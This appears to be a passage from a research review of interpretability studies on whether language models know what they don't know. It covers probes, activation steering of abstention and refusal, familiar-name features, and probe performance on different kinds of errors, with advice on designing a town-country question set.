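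The transferable information may be the fame of a question's subject rather than self-knowledge. Five of the six probes did better on cities than on the trivia they were trained for. A direction that tracked fame could produce this result, because places in GeoNames range from capitals to small towns. The extreme cases for Mistral 7B fit that explanation. Among correctly answered questions about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while those about a less famous actor and a film-maker scored lowest. Some wrong answers about famous people also scored high, such as the one about A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years.

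The city questions also have weaknesses. The researchers considered the effect of random guesses negligible, but a model can infer the country from a name like Hungerford. They also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and those replies clustered at the lowest scores. Some of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting refusals. A baseline test that requires an answer would avoid this problem.

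Directions learned from a single narrow set often transferred poorly. Those from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so they had little in common, though cities and people were a partial exception. For most models, even directions learned from trivia performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A probe trained only on the country question may therefore learn something specific to country questions, which is a good reason to keep the region question for testing.

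The sample size is less worrying. About 160 training questions gave fairly robust results, and 2,560 worked about as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The 1,020 training towns should be enough for this simple probe, though a more flexible one might need many more.

### Changing the signal

To test whether the model uses the signal, the researcher changes an unknown town's score along the probe's direction to that of a known town, and leaves everything else in the activations alone:

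new activations = old activations + (target score − old score) × w / length of w

In the two-number example, an unknown town at (1, 0.75) has a score of −1.1. Raising the score to 1.4 means adding 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.75), which gives (2.5, 2.75). This is more selective than copying all of the known town's activations, which would amount to asking about the known town.

The researcher makes the change while the model processes "Gweru: can you name the country this town lies in?" and records the probability the model assigns to "yes". The researcher then repeats the change with the baseline question, because the two results together are more informative than either alone.

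| Claim to know the country | Country named | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The signal affects the self-assessment |
| Changes | Changes too | The signal affects recall, and the claim may follow from that |
| Stays the same | Either | The signal accompanies the self-assessment, or the model also carries it elsewhere |
| Changes, along with replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | Either | The change makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything |

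Random directions of the same length are a necessary control, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt almost any reply. A related method, steering, adds a fixed amount of a direction to the activations for every question instead of moving each question's activations to a target.

### Whether answers and confidence share components

If self-assessment depends on recall, damaging the parts of the network that produce the answer should also change the model's confidence. Teplica and colleagues call this the shared circuits hypothesis. They tested it on eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five question sets: TriviaQA, WebQuestions, CounterFact and two collections of exam questions. They measured confidence by the output of the probe they had trained on 32 answers per question.

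For patching, the researchers used 100 questions from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with a clear subject. They blanked out the subject, restored activations one place at a time, and compared how much the right answer's probability and the probe's confidence recovered. Under the hypothesis, both should recover by the same fraction. For example, if blanking out the subject cuts the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10 and the probe's output from 0.90 to 0.30, a patch that restores half of the probe's loss, bringing it to 0.60, should also restore half of the answer's loss, bringing it to 0.45.

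This prediction usually accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation between places. It did better than chance, at the 5 per cent significance level, in 403 of the 414 cases in the published counts.

The team then switched off whole attention or MLP layers one at a time, across 38 combinations of model and question set. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of them, but the median share of variation explained was only 33 per cent. In a third experiment, they switched off random groups of layers and again found that the effects on accuracy and confidence were related, though often only weakly. Teplica and colleagues conclude that accuracy and confidence depend largely, though not entirely, on the same components.

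Their choice of questions limits this conclusion. For patching, they kept a question only if the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 0.05. Eight models with 100 questions each would give 800 cases, so the rule seems to have removed nearly half. The excluded cases include one in which a model was confidently wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays.

The exclusion matters because confidently wrong answers are the best cases for distinguishing a signal that the answer is correct from a signal that the model has found some answer. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in these cases the probe may be tracking the process that leads to the wrong answer. If so, it would detect that the model is retrieving an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

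The probe's position also makes shared components more likely. The probe reads the last layer at the end of the question, where the model has nearly finished computing its first answer token, so a patch that restores the answer will tend to restore the probe's input as well. Using probes at earlier layers, or the model's own claim to know, would make the test harder.

The probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence often moved in opposite directions when the answer appeared in the question. For example, when the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer but raised the probe's confidence. A designer should therefore leave places such as Guatemala City out of the country questions.

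### Whether confidence affects abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied a choice the model makes itself. The researchers turned SimpleQA into four-option questions, with wrong options written by another model, and asked 1,000 of them in four phases. The main results come from GPT-4o, except for the steering results, which come from Gemma 3 27B because steering required open weights.

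| Phase | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | GPT-4o was right on 63.7% |
| 2 | Choose an answer or abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%; lower confidence in phase 1 predicted abstention |
| 3 | The same, with steering | Gemma's abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% |
| 4 | Abstain below a stated confidence | Abstention rose with the stated threshold |

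Measuring confidence in phase 1, before the model could abstain, was a strength of the design. In phase 2, that confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its text features or the availability of relevant sources. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77 per cent.

To find a direction for steering, the researchers compared Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with its activations on 25 where the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of them. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 per cent, and steering towards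 high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The changes were at most about 6 per cent of the activations' usual size, too small to have crudely damaged the network.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers selected the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to the abstention option, so the direction may include a tendency to choose option 5 rather than options 1 to 4. They also report that 67.1 per cent of the effect came through a shift of probability from abstention to the real answers. This adds little because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so shifting probability away from abstention is nearly the same as abstaining less. Testing a direction taken from phase 1, which had no abstention option, would be more convincing.

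The instructions also make abstentions ambiguous. In phases 2 and 3, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model might therefore abstain because it doubts the options rather than its own knowledge. Some of the options were also easy to reject. For example, one question asked who had received an engineering award, and one of the four choices was "Golden Gate".

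Confidence was also only weakly linked to correctness in Gemma, the steered model. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.59. Steering therefore changed a signal that affects Gemma's behavior but contains little information about whether its answers are right.

GPT-4o had a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.90, but did not use it very effectively. It was right on 69.1 per cent of the questions it answered. Assuming its confidences followed normal curves, it would have been right on about 94 per cent if it had answered the same number of questions but only the ones it was most confident about.

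Using answer options also determined where the researchers could find the signal. At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activations predicted almost none of the variation in its later confidence. By the end of the prompt, they predicted 58 per cent. Gemma may still have had an earlier sense of whether it knew the fact, since its confidence depended on which wrong options it was about to see. Results from multiple-choice questions may therefore not apply to a town question without options.

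Multiple-choice questions also allow separate probes for the correct option and the option the model will choose. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained both. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained two different signals. A self-knowledge study needs to predict whether these signals will agree, because information about the correct option isn't enough to predict an error without information about the option the model will choose.

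### Signals for familiar names

A model's confidence may come from recognising the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata.

They asked each model for several facts about every name. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the other names, then split the data by name rather than by question into training (50 per cent), validation (10 per cent) and test (40 per cent) sets.

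To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They scored each feature by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and kept the top ones, which excluded features that worked only for one type, such as cities.

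The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "San Francisco", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the obscure place Anthon. Choosing features that worked for all four types makes it unlikely that they detected only something narrower, such as foreign-sounding city names.

The researchers then steered the chat versions of the models, which sometimes refuse questions about unfamiliar names. With the unfamiliar-name feature added, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Adding the feature could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while adding the familiar-name feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

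These changes were far larger than those in the abstention study, at about twice the usual size of the activations. But the researchers compared them with random features of the same strength, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation. The experiment that removed the feature's direction also supports a real role in refusal, because it didn't require adding anything.

The test most relevant to self-knowledge used the question "Are you sure you know the city…?", followed by the name, and required a yes or no. The small Gemma model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and adding the familiar-name feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. So the signal has some effect on the model's answers about what it knows, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

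The features indicate what the model knows and also affect its access to those facts. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unfamiliar-name feature, parts of the network that normally collect facts from the name paid less attention to the name.

The study labels each name, rather than each question, as known or unknown, so a city counts as known even if the model gets two facts about it right and several others wrong. Features chosen with these labels can't be expected to distinguish a question the model can answer, such as which country a town is in, from one it can't, such as which region. The study also discarded names with intermediate results, which made the two groups easier to separate. When the researchers instead looked for features that predicted right and wrong answers, the best one for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. That feature also responded to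 sentences about fires whose cause was still unknown, so it may represent missing information in general.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model made up a sport.

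The same arrangement can cause errors about real people. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Comparing Jordan with Batkin could not have revealed this problem, because the model had knowledge about the familiar name and none about the unfamiliar one.

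### Recall that leads to the wrong answer

A model can also get a fact wrong because it strongly associates a familiar name with another answer. For example, it may associate Barack Obama with Chicago so strongly that it gives Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such errors use much the same internal process as correct recall, so a probe can't reliably distinguish the two.

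The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions built from Wikidata with a fixed template for each relation. To classify the errors, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated with the subject if this change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

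They then tested how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

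Mistral showed the same pattern. Training LLaMA to refuse also worked much better for unassociated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new ones but only 28 per cent of associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new associated errors.

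Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Part of the contrast follows from how they defined the groups. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as the average right answer did, so these errors had to resemble right answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, and point to similar patterns when they disrupted other parts of the network.

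The conclusion is also slightly too strong if it means that there is no information about correctness. The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, while page views scored 0.48, so the probe detected something beyond popularity. But 0.69 is too low to rely on, and this experiment can't show whether the extra information concerns truth or some other difference between the questions.

The mix of errors in a question set can hide this weakness. Only 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on those errors and 0.93 on the others would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. Rare subjects make the problem worse. Questions about the least popular subjects produced unassociated errors 94 per cent of the time and associated errors only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 34 and 14 per cent for the most popular subjects. Choosing obscure towns to get more errors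 therefore tends to select the errors that a probe can detect most easily.

For the worked set, the researcher can use the 32 baseline answers to separate types of error without relying on the model's internals. Always placing Osh in Uzbekistan is a stable error, while naming a different country in nearly every answer suggests that the model has little information about the town. The researcher should report the probe's AUROC for right answers against each group of errors.

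The 136 expected errors in the new-town block may include too few stable ones. With 204 right answers and 40 stable errors, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04. Adding towns near borders, or towns whose names suggest a neighbouring country, should produce more stable errors. The researcher should choose these towns from maps and spelling before running the model, and put them in a separate block so that they don't change the main score.
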